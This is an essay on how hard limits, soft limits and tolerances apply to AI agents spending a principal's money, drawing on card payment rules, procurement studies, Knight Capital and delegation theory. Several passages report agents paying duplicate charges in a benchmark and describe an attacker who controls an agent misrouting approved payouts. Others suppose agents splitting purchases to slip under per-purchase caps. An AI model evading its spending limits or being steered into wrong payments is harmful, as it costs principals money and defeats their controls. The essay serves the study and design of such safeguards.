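# Hard limits and tolerances for autonomous agents that spend a principal's money

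## What an agent is given when it may spend someone else's money

People often spend money that belongs to someone else, as when an office manager orders paper on the company's card or a broker buys shares with a client's savings. Economists and lawyers call the person or organisation whose money it is, and whose wishes count, the *principal*, and whoever acts for the principal the *agent*. The agent can now be an AI system that finds a product, fills in the checkout page and starts the payment. In September 2026 Mastercard began letting cardholders give an AI agent a virtual card (a card number without a physical card) that it can use online without checking in before each purchase (Sataua, 2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*). Payments executives in Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* say AI agents still make only a small number of card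 purchases, but they expect many more.

The principal gives the agent a *mandate*, a recorded statement of what the agent may buy or pay, within which limits and until when. It might be one sentence in a chat window or a page of settings on a company card. Most mandates include a numerical limit, and the hard question is how to treat payments slightly above it. If they all fail, the principal knows the most they can lose but misses some purchases they wanted. If some go through, the agent finishes more jobs but exposes more of the principal's money to its own mistakes and to sellers who charge whatever the limit allows.

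Someone whose printer has died might tell an agent to buy a new one and spend up to $200. If the $200 is a *hard limit*, or cap, software refuses any payment above it, whatever the reason. If it is a *soft limit*, the software warns about a payment above $200, but the payment can still go ahead. Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a guide for businesses that give cards to AI agents, suggests a warning of this kind, sent to the cardholder once the agent has used, say, 80% of its monthly budget. The principal might also add a *tolerance*, an amount or percentage by which a payment may exceed the figure they named. They can then set a *backstop*, a hard limit above the tolerance. A backstop is useful when the tolerance is vague ("a little over is fine"), because something still has to stop a payment of $900.

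The agent has *bounded discretion*, the freedom to choose within these limits, which the principal set in advance. It picks the model, the shop and perhaps the delivery speed. Designers of payment systems for AI tend to want tighter limits for an AI agent than for a human. *Agent Authorization*, part of the documentation for AP2, an open payment protocol that Google Cloud announced in 2025, explains that this is because an AI agent's processes are not deterministic, so even a well-behaved agent can do something unexpected.

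### Permission to pay and the means to pay

A mandate gives the agent authority, which is the principal's permission to pay. The ability to pay comes separately, from holding a working card number, wallet key or login. If someone pastes their card details into a chat and adds "up to $200", the agent has authority to spend up to $200 but is able to spend up to the card's credit limit.

The limit an agent works to can also become out of date during a task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the principal realises that they meant $10,000 and changes the figure in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and it closes a deal above the intended limit. The practical recourse is then the marketplace's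 dispute process.

Authority without ability is common too. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US credit-card issuer by purchase volume, has been blocking AI agents even when its own customers gave them their card details, according to people familiar with the matter whom Mint cited. The customers had said yes and the agents still could not pay. (Executives at other large banks doubt that anyone can reliably spot the bots, so the block may leak.)

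Payment companies mostly limit what an agent can do with money to what it has been authorized to do. The agent version of Stripe's Link wallet, launched in April 2026, gives the agent a one-time card that Stripe can restrict by amount, currency and merchant, and never the customer's real card details (Hill, *Giving agents the ability to pay*). *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes much the same for companies. In its example, an agent pays a routine $3,800 invoice, within limits of $5,000 and $25,000 and a list of approved vendors, without having unrestricted access to the company's bank account.

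A one-time card with a $200 limit would do only roughly this for the printer, because the card's limit and what the principal means by $200 may not include the same charges.

### From the price to the final total

The printer costs $189, plus $6 for shipping and $15.12 for sales tax, which is 8% of the price. The *final total* is what the shop charges after tax, shipping, fees and any currency conversion, which here is $210.12. An agent that compared the $189 on the product page with the $200 in its mandate would calculate that the purchase was $11 under the limit, when it was $10.12 over.

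This case is easy because the shop knows the final price, taxes and shipping costs before anyone pays, and the agent only has to wait for them. Mastercard's Agent Connect, a service that links agents with shops, has agents confirm these figures before paying, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard launches Agent Connect for AI commerce*.

Plenty of purchases have no final total until later:

- If the shop charges in another currency, Stripe treats the amount in the card's own currency as an expectation until the shop collects the money.
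- An online grocer runs out of the coffee on the order and packs a dearer one.
- A customer adds a $1 tip after the café has already put through $5.
- Fuel, parking and electric-car charging have a price only once the customer has finished. When a driver swipes a card at a petrol pump, Visa starts with a request for $175 and sends the real figure afterwards, as Increase's *Card payment lifecycle* explains.

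### A card payment, and where it can fail

Cards cope with late changes by splitting a payment into stages, and a limit works at some stages and has no effect at others.

At *authorisation*, the shop's bank sends a request through the card network to the issuer, the bank or company that gave out the card. The issuer approves or declines it within seconds. Approval places a *hold*, which sets the money aside without moving it. While the hold lasts, the shop can release part of it or ask for more. Increase, which processes card payments for issuers, gives the example of a hotel that holds a $100 deposit and releases $80 after the guest runs up $20 in room charges. At *capture* the shop asks for the money, and at *settlement* the money moves. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, capture happens within 24 hours for most purchases, though hotels, airlines and car-rental companies can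 take up to 31 days.

Before the payment request goes out, the agent can decide against the purchase, the shop can turn the agent away, or whoever holds the card details can decline to release them. The card issuer can then refuse to authorise the payment. On a Stripe card, the fixed rules run first. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* describes caps per purchase or per month, and blocks on kinds of merchant or whole countries. If the purchase passes those, Stripe sends its details to the card owner's software, which by default has two seconds to approve or decline it. If the software doesn't answer in time, the card's standing rules decide.

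Stripe does not apply spending limits or other spending controls at capture, and a capture on an approved authorisation always succeeds.

A hard limit that is checked only at authorisation can be exceeded, because card networks let shops capture more than they authorised. Restaurants sometimes settle the bill with the tip included without sending a second authorisation request. Some payments even settle with no authorisation at all (the trade name is a "force push"), although issuers can dispute those. The networks have also written tolerances into their rules. Visa's *Expanded Eligibility for Estimates and Incremental Authorizations* (2019) reminded online grocers that they could settle up to 15% above the authorised amount when an estimate fell short or a customer added a tip. Under that rule, an order authorised at $200 could settle at $230, even if the agent had a $200 hard limit that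 worked as designed. Toast's *MasterCard*, a support page for restaurants, describes a 20% allowance for tips on US orders that customers pay for without presenting the card.

These allowances are a matter of policy, and Visa has restricted them in places. The payment processor Elavon (2021) told merchants that Visa had removed its allowance in the European Economic Area and let online shops there seek advance approval for an amount they expected to change. Visa's *Authorization and Reversal Processing Requirements for Merchants* (2023) is stricter for fuel pumps, laundries and other unattended machines, which must stop when the purchase reaches the authorised amount. A pump can enforce this hard limit because it can stop dispensing fuel.

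Once a payment has settled, the principal can only try to get money back. Stripe gives the example of a merchant that authorised $75 but collected $92, and shows how an agent could notice the difference and dispute the extra $17.

### When the principal is watching and when they are not

Little of this is a problem when the principal is at the screen. They see $210.12 and decide on the spot whether to pay it, so the limit in the mandate hardly matters.

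AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. When the human is present, the principal sees the finished checkout, including items and price, and approves that purchase and its payment. When the human is not present, the principal approves constraints in advance, and the agent later puts together a purchase that fits them and signs for it on the principal's behalf. The payments company Worldline gives the example of buying a particular one-way flight when the price drops below €300. The principal would not be there to clarify whether that limit was supposed to include a checked bag.

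When the principal is not there to approve a purchase, the constraints have to limit what the agent buys. Under AP2, the merchant checks the goods against them, and the firm that supplies the card details checks the payment, as does the card network in some cases. Each is a *verifier*, a party whose software compares a payment with the mandate (here a signed digital one), and must reject a purchase that breaks a constraint.

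Companies are moving, with some hesitation, from requiring a person to approve each purchase to letting agents buy alone under conditions set beforehand. When the Link wallet launched in April, it required a person to approve every request, and Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and decide when an agent could go ahead alone. Mastercard's September product already allows purchases without approval, though cardholders can still require it. Shoppers seem less keen. Sataua reported a survey for the payments company ACI Worldwide in which only 7% of US and UK consumers who buy fashion items would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions they had set beforehand. Clothes are probably a hard case because fit and taste are difficult to specify, and the figure might be higher for products like printer paper.

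### Four ways a limit can turn out

When the principal is absent, the limit determines whether the agent makes a purchase. The result is good if it matches what the principal would have wanted at the final total. The highest final total at which they would still want the purchase is their *walk-away price*. They may never have told anyone this price, or worked it out themselves.

| | The principal wanted the purchase | The principal did not want it |
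|---|---|---|
| The limit let it through | Right payment | Wrong payment |
| The limit blocked it | Wrong refusal | Right refusal |

Wrong refusals often result from how card payments work. True Link, which provides cards with spending limits, warns that some merchants authorise more than the purchase price to cover a possible tip or hotel extras. A $90 hotel room can therefore be declined under a $100 limit because the hotel tried to authorise $150.

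Wrong payments are more varied, and many of them don't involve overspending. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 AI models small budgets to buy financial data from simulated sellers. In one task the budget was $0.024, and a seller asked for a second payment for a filing sheet that the agent had already bought. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid the extra $0.001 and failed the task, though its total of $0.013 was well under budget. Claude Opus 5.5 declined the repeat charge, bought the sheet from another seller for $0.010, and passed with a total of $0.022. No cap on total spending could have blocked the failed run while allowing the correct one, which spent more. Across all 12 models, agents paid again in 52 of 108 such encounters. The sums were tiny and the sellers were built to cheat, so the rate is weak evidence of how often agents would pay twice at ordinary shops, but it shows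 that they can make this mistake.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) construct a worse case in *ActWithin*. A payer approves four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units, with one alternative recipient for each, and allows at most one recipient to change. The business then decides to send the 12 units to the alternative recipient and leave the rest unchanged. An attacker who controls the agent instead pays the 12 units to the original recipient and the three small sums to the alternatives. Every transfer has an approved recipient, the right amount and a valid signature, and the total matches the payer's budget of 24 units, but all of the money has gone to the wrong people. A cap of 12 units on payments to alternative recipients, the lowest that still permits every approved plan, does not stop this, because the three small payments also total 12.

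A limit on the amount guards against one kind of wrong payment, the kind that costs too much, as in the printer example.

### The $210.12 printer

With a final total of $210.12 and an instruction to spend up to $200, three versions of the rule give these results:

| Rule | Highest final total allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict cap | $200.00 | Refused, $10.12 over |
| 5% tolerance | $210.00 | Refused, 12 cents over |
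| 10% tolerance | $220.00 | Allowed, $9.88 to spare |

Whether each result is right depends on the principal's walk-away price. If the principal would have paid up to $215, the agent is wrong to refuse under the strict cap and the 5% tolerance, and right to pay under the 10% tolerance. If the principal would have paid no more than $205, both refusals are right, and under the 10% tolerance the agent pays more for the printer than the principal was willing to.

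Refusing a purchase over 12 cents looks silly, but widening the tolerance would only move the cutoff. At 10%, the software would still refuse a printer with a final total of $220.01 because it is one cent over. A tolerance may therefore be nothing more than a higher cap.

A simpler fix is to state what the limit covers. At this shop, with 8% tax and $6 shipping, a strict $200 cap on the final total allows only printers priced at $179.63 or less, which would surprise a principal who had the price tag in mind. If the mandate had said "$200 before tax and shipping", the agent could have bought the $189 printer without any tolerance.

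## Compare what strict limits and loose limits have cost

Governments chose between strict and loose spending limits long before AI agents existed, and they publish enough about their purchases for economists to estimate what each choice cost. The officials who buy a ministry's printers, road repairs and cleaning contracts are agents who spend taxpayers' money. Most countries set a *threshold*, a contract value above which officials must hold an open auction or follow another long procedure with more paperwork. Below it, they can buy quickly and often have some freedom to choose the supplier.

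This is less strict than the $200 cap on the printer, since an official who needs to spend more can still do so with extra work and delay. The studies therefore show the effect of a limit that is inconvenient to cross. A limit that nobody can cross should block at least as many purchases.

### Purchases that strict rules prevented

US federal buyers could use a simplified procedure for contracts worth up to $100,000 until the start of fiscal year 2011, when the limit rose to $150,000. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2021) uses federal contract records from 2006 to 2016 to study how buyers responded.

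Many contracts came in just under the threshold and few just above it, a pattern economists call *bunching*. An office that needs a $108,000 contract can contribute to this pattern by trimming the contract to $99,000 or by giving up on the purchase. To separate these effects, Carril estimated what contracts after 2011 would have looked like if the threshold had stayed at $100,000, then compared his estimate with the actual contracts. If offices had only been trimming, the higher threshold would have changed the sizes of contracts but not their number. Instead, it led to more than 4,000 additional contracts a year, worth $546 million. That is equivalent to 7.5% of all contracts between $50,000 and $300,000.

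This is about as close as research on human buyers gets to a count of wrong refusals. It might be too high, because taxpayers may have been better off without some of those 4,000 purchases. But Carril doesn't think the strict rules were mainly stopping waste. Contracts that went through the full procedure did worse on all of his measures, including delays, cost overruns and early termination.

He then built a model with two kinds of official: those who try to get the government a good deal, and those who overpay, through corruption or plain inefficiency. Strict rules stop the second kind from overpaying, but they impose paperwork on everybody. When Carril fitted the model to the data, the paperwork cost an average of $12,800 per contract, and officials of the first kind ran more than 82% of the purchases. On those numbers the best threshold would be $345,000. (The model values each purchase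 at what it was worth to the agency that bought it. Taxpayers might value it at less.)

Carril studied a rule change that applied to everyone at once. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, by Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, reports an experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and about 600 of its procurement officers. Some officers got more autonomy from the auditors who approve payments in advance, some got bonuses for good performance, and some got both. Autonomy alone lowered the prices officers paid by about 9%, with no loss of quality. Bonuses had little effect on average.

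Autonomy helped most where the auditor tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year, while bonuses worked only where the auditor didn't cause such delays. This makes sense, because an officer can't earn a bonus for a good price if the seller is fed up with waiting for the money. VoxDev's *Autonomy* recommends giving officials more freedom and auditing their purchases rigorously afterwards.

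Strict limits with an end date can cause wrong payments as well as wrong refusals. US agencies generally lose whatever they haven't spent by the end of the fiscal year. Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* that federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the year as in an average week before it. The information technology projects they bought that week got substantially lower quality ratings, so the agencies stayed within their caps but still wasted money. A card budget that resets each month could have the same effect on a person who hates to see it go unused, or on an AI agent told to make full use of it.

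### What buyers did with more freedom

In 2011 the Hungarian parliament let public buyers skip the open auction for contracts they expected to be worth less than 25 million forints (about $90,000) and instead invite at least three firms of their choice. In *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, Szucs (2017) matched about 51,000 contracts from 2009 to 2014 to the winning firms' accounts and political connections. Invitations quickly rose from about 3.5% of contracts to more than half.

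The buyers also wrote the estimates that decided which procedure applied, and after the reform many of these estimates were just below 25 million. The firms that won contracts there were about 32% less productive than the firms that won just above the threshold, and prices were 9% higher relative to the buyers' estimates.

Buyers' discretion explains only part of the gap, because buyers who would have ended up with weak firms anyway were the keenest to avoid auctions. After correcting for this, Szucs estimated that discretion raised prices by 8% and lowered the winning firm's productivity by 12%. A second method gave 6% and 10%. He also found signs of favouritism. If a firm with ties to the governing party was bidding, buyers would buy less, giving up an extra 25 percentage points of the contract's value, to stay under the threshold and keep their choice of supplier. The 2024 journal version,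 *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, still finds that discretion raises prices and gives contracts to less productive firms.

Szucs estimated that the reform raised prices by about 2 cents on the dollar across all planned spending, which is less than the gap at the threshold suggests. One reason is that the worst buyers had to shrink their contracts to qualify.

Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found bunching in the Czech Republic too, after public bodies there gained the right to preselect contractors below certain thresholds. The manipulated contracts were about three times as likely to go to firms with anonymous owners, which could hide an official's interest in the winner.

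Results were better in Italy. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2017) compares public works just above a threshold, where buyers had to hold an open auction, with works just below it, where buyers could choose whom to invite. The method assumes that projects on the two sides are otherwise alike, which is false if buyers have been pushing projects under the threshold. The economists therefore excluded road works, where they had found bunching.

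When Italian buyers had more freedom, they were more likely to give work to the same firm repeatedly. In Hungary that might well have been favouritism, but in Italy winners' discounts were no smaller and renegotiations were no more costly. In their VoxEU summary, the economists add that past winners delivered faster when a buyer picked them again, and that contractors with better records were more likely to win further work. They conclude that buyers were mostly going back to firms that had done a good job, though they warn that this might not hold in countries with lighter regulation than Italy's.

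A buyer who keeps going back to a good contractor could also be taking its bribes. *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2020) looked for this directly by matching the firms in over 200,000 public auctions to a confidential list of people whom Italy's domestic security agency suspected of crimes including corruption. Italy had meanwhile raised the ceiling for discretionary contracts from €300,000 to €1 million. Negotiated deals, in which officials invite the bidders, rose from under 20% of auctions before 2008 to nearly 80% by 2016.

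Decarolis and colleagues estimate that discretion increased wins by firms suspected of corruption by only 0.05%. The problem was mostly in auctions where officials invited fewer firms than the law required and in those where they scored bids on criteria besides price. Inviting too few firms made a suspected firm 1.9 percentage points more likely to win (such firms won about 17% of public works overall). Auctions with little competition made up about 6% of the discretionary ones. The security agency's list can only include people who attracted suspicion, so the study would miss corruption that nobody noticed.

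### Why the studies disagree

The usual explanation is that discretion works only in countries with good institutions. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) cites earlier research in support of this. I would put more weight on the details of each case, because "institutions" covers several things that a principal could change separately.

One of them is what the official gains by staying under the threshold. In the US it was mainly relief from paperwork, and in Hungary it was the power to choose who could bid. In Colombia, buyers must hold an auction at every value and can't handpick the bidders, so staying under a threshold only gets them a simpler auction. Ivars and Olave Cruz found plenty of bunching there but almost no harm. The number of bids and the rate of repeat winners stayed about the same, and the government paid less in total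 because buyers had trimmed the contracts. So bunching by itself doesn't show that anyone is stealing, and quite often it shows that a procedure is annoying.

The best threshold also depends heavily on the agents' bias. Carril finds that most American officials want roughly what the government wants, so the best threshold in that model is high. Szucs models Hungarian buyers who would sacrifice value to favor a connected firm, and puts the best threshold at about 6 million forints ($21,000), about a sixteenth of Carril's figure. Neither figure should be applied directly to another setting.

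The effect of loosening limits also depends on who monitors the spending. In Italy, officials under suspicion were more likely than others to choose the two risky kinds of auction, yet local administrations with at least one suspected official used those auctions less than others did. Decarolis and colleagues interpret this as superiors restricting discretion where they distrusted the staff, which would help explain why looser national rules did so little damage. In Punjab, the monitors were part of the problem. Taking power away from an auditor who delays everything is a different reform from taking it away from a good one, even if both are called "more autonomy".

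The studies also measure different outcomes. Carril looks at how contracts went after the award, and Szucs looks at prices and the productivity of the winning firms. An official could do well on one measure and badly on the other, for instance by paying a bit too much to a firm that always finishes on time. I suspect this accounts for some of the gap between the American and Hungarian results, though not for the favours to connected firms.

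### Knight Capital's limits

These buyers were all people who handled their contracts one at a time. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, let software place its orders, and in 2012 it lost more than $460 million because it had no hard limit on the total. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm.

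One of Knight's programs split customer orders into smaller ones and sent those to the stock exchanges. In July 2012 a technician updated the program on seven of its eight servers but missed the last one, which still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. A change in 2005 broke this check, and nobody had tested the code since.

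On the morning of August 1, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending out new orders after those had been filled. After about 45 minutes, Knight had made 4 million trades. It held about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of stock it didn't own.

One of Knight's limits kept the price of each order within 9.5% of the market price. It didn't apply to these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened, and it wouldn't have helped much anyway, because most of the damage came from the number of orders. Any cap on single purchases has this weakness, since every purchase can pass while the total keeps growing.

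Knight had a second limit, which capped the position at $2 million in the account where the stray shares were piling up. The firm was adding an average of about $2.5 million of unwanted positions every second, so an automatic stop at $2 million could have ended the episode almost as soon as it began. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

Knight had a screen for staff to watch. The screen didn't show the limits, so they had to know them by heart, and it lagged when trading was heavy. An internal system had also sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When engineers tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then malfunctioned in the same way.

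Knight relied on what this report calls a soft limit, with no backstop if people missed the warning. This is a single case, remembered because it was so bad, and it can't show how many good trades a strict limit would have refused in earlier years. But a firm-wide stop set well above Knight's normal daily positions would rarely have blocked good trades, and it could have prevented most of the $460 million loss.

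### What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent has no relatives to favour and isn't hoping for a job with a supplier, so the favouritism that Szucs found shouldn't carry over directly, though sellers can find other ways to influence its choices. AI agents can still waste money by mistake. An older Italian study by Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, which Decarolis and colleagues cite, found that passive waste, which benefits no official, was more common than active waste, which does. Many AI agents in *Agent Money Benchmark* wasted money passively by paying twice for the same data.

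The human studies found that freedom did best where officials were honest, but some of the reasons for that don't apply to software. The finding therefore supports loose limits for agents less than it might seem to.

Carril's $12,800 per contract is the cost of following rules for people who have to plan, document and negotiate. An AI agent can collect three quotes or fill in a long form for almost nothing, so a rule that would be red tape for an official may cost very little when an agent follows it. The rules that cost the most are those that make the agent stop and wait for a person. A principal can therefore require many more automatic checks than a government would impose on its staff, but should be about as sparing with human approvals.

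The advice from Punjab, to give freedom and audit afterwards, is also weaker for AI agents. An officer who expects an audit has reason to buy carefully, because their career is at stake. Auditing an AI agent mostly helps the principal decide what to change before the next purchase, but the money for this one has already been spent. The Italian practice of restricting discretion where there is already reason for distrust should work at least as well with software, because the principal can lower one agent's limit without offending anybody.

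Bunching could get worse with AI agents. Ivars and Olave Cruz distinguish between shifting, where a buyer shrinks a contract to fit under the threshold, and splitting, where they divide it into several smaller ones. In their model, buyers facing a low threshold prefer to shrink the contract because each extra auction takes time and trouble. Carril also saw little sign of splitting in the US. But an AI agent can go through a checkout five times almost as easily as once. If its cap applies to each purchase and it is told to finish the whole job, it may well split the job without intending to cheat. A cap on total spending would stop this if it covered everything the agent buys for that job.

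Shifting would be harder to notice. With a strict $200 cap on the final total, the agent from the printer example might buy a worse printer priced at $179. The payment would go through with no refusal on record, though the principal would gladly have paid $10 more for the better printer. A principal with many agents can look for shifting as economists do, by checking whether unusually many purchases fall just below the cap. That pattern wouldn't prove shifting, because sellers who know the limit could produce it by pricing up to the cap.

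The biggest difference between human buyers and AI agents is how their errors add up. The US government has over 35,000 contracting officers, and on any given day most of them are making different mistakes or none. If thousands of people use the same AI model to shop, a single flaw could affect all of their purchases in the same hour. An average such as Hungary's 2 cents on the dollar is little help in predicting a day like that. The SEC has similarly noted that the speed of trading software can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. It is therefore consistent to treat the human studies as a reason for some slack on individual purchases, at least when the agent is unbiased, and Knight as a reason for a hard stop on the total.

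How much slack is worth having depends on how often a strict cap would block something the principal wanted, which is hard to count because there is no record of purchases that never happened. Carril's method would work here too. A principal could raise the cap for a few weeks, with a backstop in place, and see which additional purchases appear. The principal could then ask the people who were paying whether they were glad to have those purchases, which Carril had no way of doing with 4,000 government contracts.

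## Decide how much discretion the agent should have

The American and Hungarian studies suggested that a principal can give more discretion to agents who share the principal's goals. Economists have a general theory of how tightly to restrict an agent, a question they call the *delegation problem*. According to *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2013), Bengt Holmström defined the problem in 1977.

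In the delegation problem, the agent knows the circumstances and the principal doesn't. When the agent is buying a printer, these might include which models are in stock and which work with the office's laptops. The agent also has a *bias*, a consistent difference between what it would choose and what the principal would choose. The principal can't pay the agent extra for choosing well and can only decide beforehand which amounts the agent may spend. The agent then spends whichever permitted amount it prefers.

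The principal gains nothing by asking the agent about the circumstances and promising to act on the answer according to a fixed rule, compared with offering the agent a set of permitted choices. An agent that knows the rule will give whatever answer leads to the amount it likes best, so it is in effect choosing from the amounts the rule allows. Ball and Gao (2023) note this equivalence in *Benefiting from Bias*.

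The theory applies even if an AI agent doesn't like anything. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) says an AI's "preferences" may just be shorthand for coherent choices. On that reading, an agent that regularly buys printers costing $20 more than the ones its principal would have picked has a bias of $20, whatever the cause.

### The best cap for an agent that likes to spend

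In the standard case, s is the amount the principal would want to spend if they knew the circumstances, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. For the printer, 0 could stand for $100 and 1 for $300. The agent always wants to spend s + b, where b is its bias. The principal's loss is the square of the gap between s and what the agent spends, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

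If the agent has full discretion, it always overspends by b, so the loss is b². If the principal fixes the amount in advance, the best choice is 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Now suppose the principal sets a cap, c:

- When s is below c − b, the agent spends what it likes and the loss is b².
- When s is above c − b, the agent spends exactly c and the loss is (c − s)².

The average loss over all values of s is b²c + (1 − c)³/3 − 2b³/3. Its derivative with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. That is the best cap as long as b is at most 1/2. An agent with a larger bias would want more than the cap for every value of s, so the principal might as well fix the amount at 0.5.

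At the best cap the average loss is b² − 4b³/3. With a bias of 0.1, or $20 on the printer scale, the three rules compare like this:

| Rule | Average loss | Typical miss (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at 0.9 ($280) | 0.0087 | $18.60 |
| Full discretion | 0.01 | $20 |
| Fixed amount of 0.5 ($200) | 0.083 | $58 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from letting the agent choose at all, and the cap adds little. But the agent in this calculation never misses by more than $20, so the result doesn't account for errors like Knight Capital's runaway orders, which are the strongest reason to have a cap.

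The cap of 0.9 is the middle of the range where it binds, from s = 0.8 to s = 1. In Ball and Gao's general version, the best cap is the amount the principal would choose if they knew only that the agent wanted at least that much. In dollars, the agent pays $280 whenever the right amount is between $260 and $300. Even with the best cap, the agent therefore spends too little in the tenth of cases where the right amount is above $280.

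A larger bias makes a request for a lot of money weaker evidence that the purchase needs it, so the principal should set a lower cap. With a bias of 0.25, the best cap is 0.75, or $250. With a bias of 0.5, the best cap is 0.5, and the agent's knowledge is useless because it always wants to spend at least that much. An agent too biased for full discretion can still be worth using under a cap. At a bias of 0.3, for example, the average loss is 0.09 with full discretion, 0.083 with a fixed amount, and 0.054 with a cap of 0.7.

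### Gaps and floors

A cap is one case of *interval delegation*, in which the agent may choose any amount between a minimum and a maximum. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) show that an interval is the best set of amounts to allow when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Amador and Bagwell extend this result beyond squared losses. They find that for an agent that always leans towards spending more, a cap is the best rule in a broad range of settings if high values of s are at least as common as low ones. Their main example is world trade, where governments promise not to raise a tariff above an agreed level and often charge less.

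If high values are rare, the principal may do better by forbidding some amounts in the middle. Suppose they forbid everything between $180 and $220 to an agent with a $20 bias. If the right amount is $170, the agent pays $180 instead of $190, which is $10 closer. If the right amount is $190, it pays $220 instead of $210, which is $10 further off. When both kinds of case are equally common, the gap raises the average loss on the affected purchases by a third. It helps only if the lower cases are more than twice as common as the higher ones. For a smooth distribution, Ball and Gao show that gaps don't help unless the frequency falls fast enough as s rises, and the smaller the bias, the faster it must fall. So a principal with a nearly unbiased agent can usually ignore gaps.

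An agent told to save money might lean the other way and keep buying the cheapest printer in the shop. The principal's remedy is then a floor at b instead of a cap.

Gaps and floors can also make an agent work harder. Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon (2024), in *Delegation with Endogenous States*, describe a chief executive who sends a manager to open a new branch and sets a minimum number of employees. The manager then has to find customers or be responsible for a large branch with low sales. Ball and Gao study an agent that must make an effort to learn the circumstances. If its bias is small, the best rule forbids amounts close to the one it would choose without that effort. For the printer, the agent would choose about $220, the average right amount plus $20. If it couldn't spend about that much, it would have more reason to find out whether the office needed a cheap printer or an expensive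 one.

This only works if the agent cares about choosing the right amount. An AI agent that doesn't care would spend an amount at the edge of the gap without comparing prices. Software can compare prices with little effort, so the principal would do better to require the comparison directly.

Sometimes the best set of permitted amounts is a short list. In 1991 Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed that if the agent's bias changes steeply with the circumstances, the principal may do best to allow just two amounts. In *Generalized Delegation*, Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025) work out when lists, or lists combined with ranges, work better than a single range. They mention charities that suggest a few donation amounts and hospitals that have volunteers choose from set shifts.

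### When the principal has no idea what to expect

All of these rules require the principal to know how often each circumstance comes up, which someone in their first week with a shopping agent doesn't know. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, keep the biased agent and the squared losses but judge each rule by its loss in the worst circumstance instead of its average loss.

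Judged by worst-case loss, a fixed cap is no better than full discretion. Any fixed set of permitted amounts that leaves the agent a real choice will, in some circumstance, let it overspend by at least its bias b. The worst loss is then at least b², which is also the worst loss under full discretion. The only other candidate is to give the agent no choice and fix the amount at 0.5, which has a worst loss of 0.25. Among fixed rules, the principal should therefore give full discretion if b is below 1/2 and none if it is above.

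The principal can do better by choosing the rule at random. In an example from He and colleagues, where the bias is 1/2, the agent must spend exactly 0.25 with probability 1/3 and may spend anything from 0.5 to 1 with probability 2/3.

| Right amount | Loss if the agent must spend 0.25 | Loss if it may spend 0.5 to 1 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
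| 1 | 0.5625 | 0 | 0.1875 |

The fixed amount does badly when the principal needs a lot, and the range does badly when they need a small or medium amount. Mixing the two lowers the worst expected loss from 0.25 to 0.1875.

The best rule overall has three parts: a default amount that the agent may always spend, a gap of forbidden amounts just above it, and, in some draws, a higher range whose ends are random. With a bias of 1/2, the default is about 0.408 and the gap runs up to 0.592. When the right amount is 0, the agent would like to spend 0.5, so it would choose 0.45 over the default if the principal allowed it. The gap therefore has to cover every amount closer to 0.5 than 0.408 is. The worst expected loss under this rule is the default squared, or 0.166.

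Universities already do something like this, as He and colleagues point out. A dean may let a department make a standard salary offer on its own, but may also approve an offer in a much higher range for an exceptional candidate. The principal can also run the random rule in stages, first announcing the bottom of the higher range. The agent then keeps the default or applies for more, and a lottery determines whether the application succeeds.

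For most shopping agents, though, the rule isn't worth the trouble, because the gap shrinks very fast as the bias gets smaller. At a bias of 0.1, the formula gives a gap of about a quarter of a cent on the printer scale, and the worst loss falls only from 0.01 to 0.009999.

Preparing for the worst also raises the average loss if the worst is rare. With a bias of 1/2 and every circumstance equally likely, the best random rule has an average loss of about 0.146, compared with 0.083 for always spending 0.5. So a principal who has some purchase records should use them. Even a rough average helps, since He and colleagues cite research in which a principal who knows only the average circumstance should go back to an interval, sometimes with random ends.

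A software agent that loses the lottery could submit the same purchase again until it wins, so the system would have to recognise the resubmitted purchase and refuse to draw again.

### When nobody knows the agent's bias

The principal may know the circumstances well and still have little idea how biased the agent is, especially after the company behind it has released a new model. Bergemann and colleagues study this case with a cap that, they say, could stand for a spending limit. They find that the best cap is 1 − √(m² + v), where m is the average of the biases the principal thinks possible and v is their variance. (The formula holds as long as no possible bias is larger than the cap itself.)

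If the principal knows that the bias is 0.1, the cap is 0.9, as before. If they think it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the cap drops to about 0.86, or $272 instead of $280, even though the average bias is still 0.1. Loss grows with the square of the error, so the possibility of a large bias raises the expected loss by more than the possibility of no bias lowers it.

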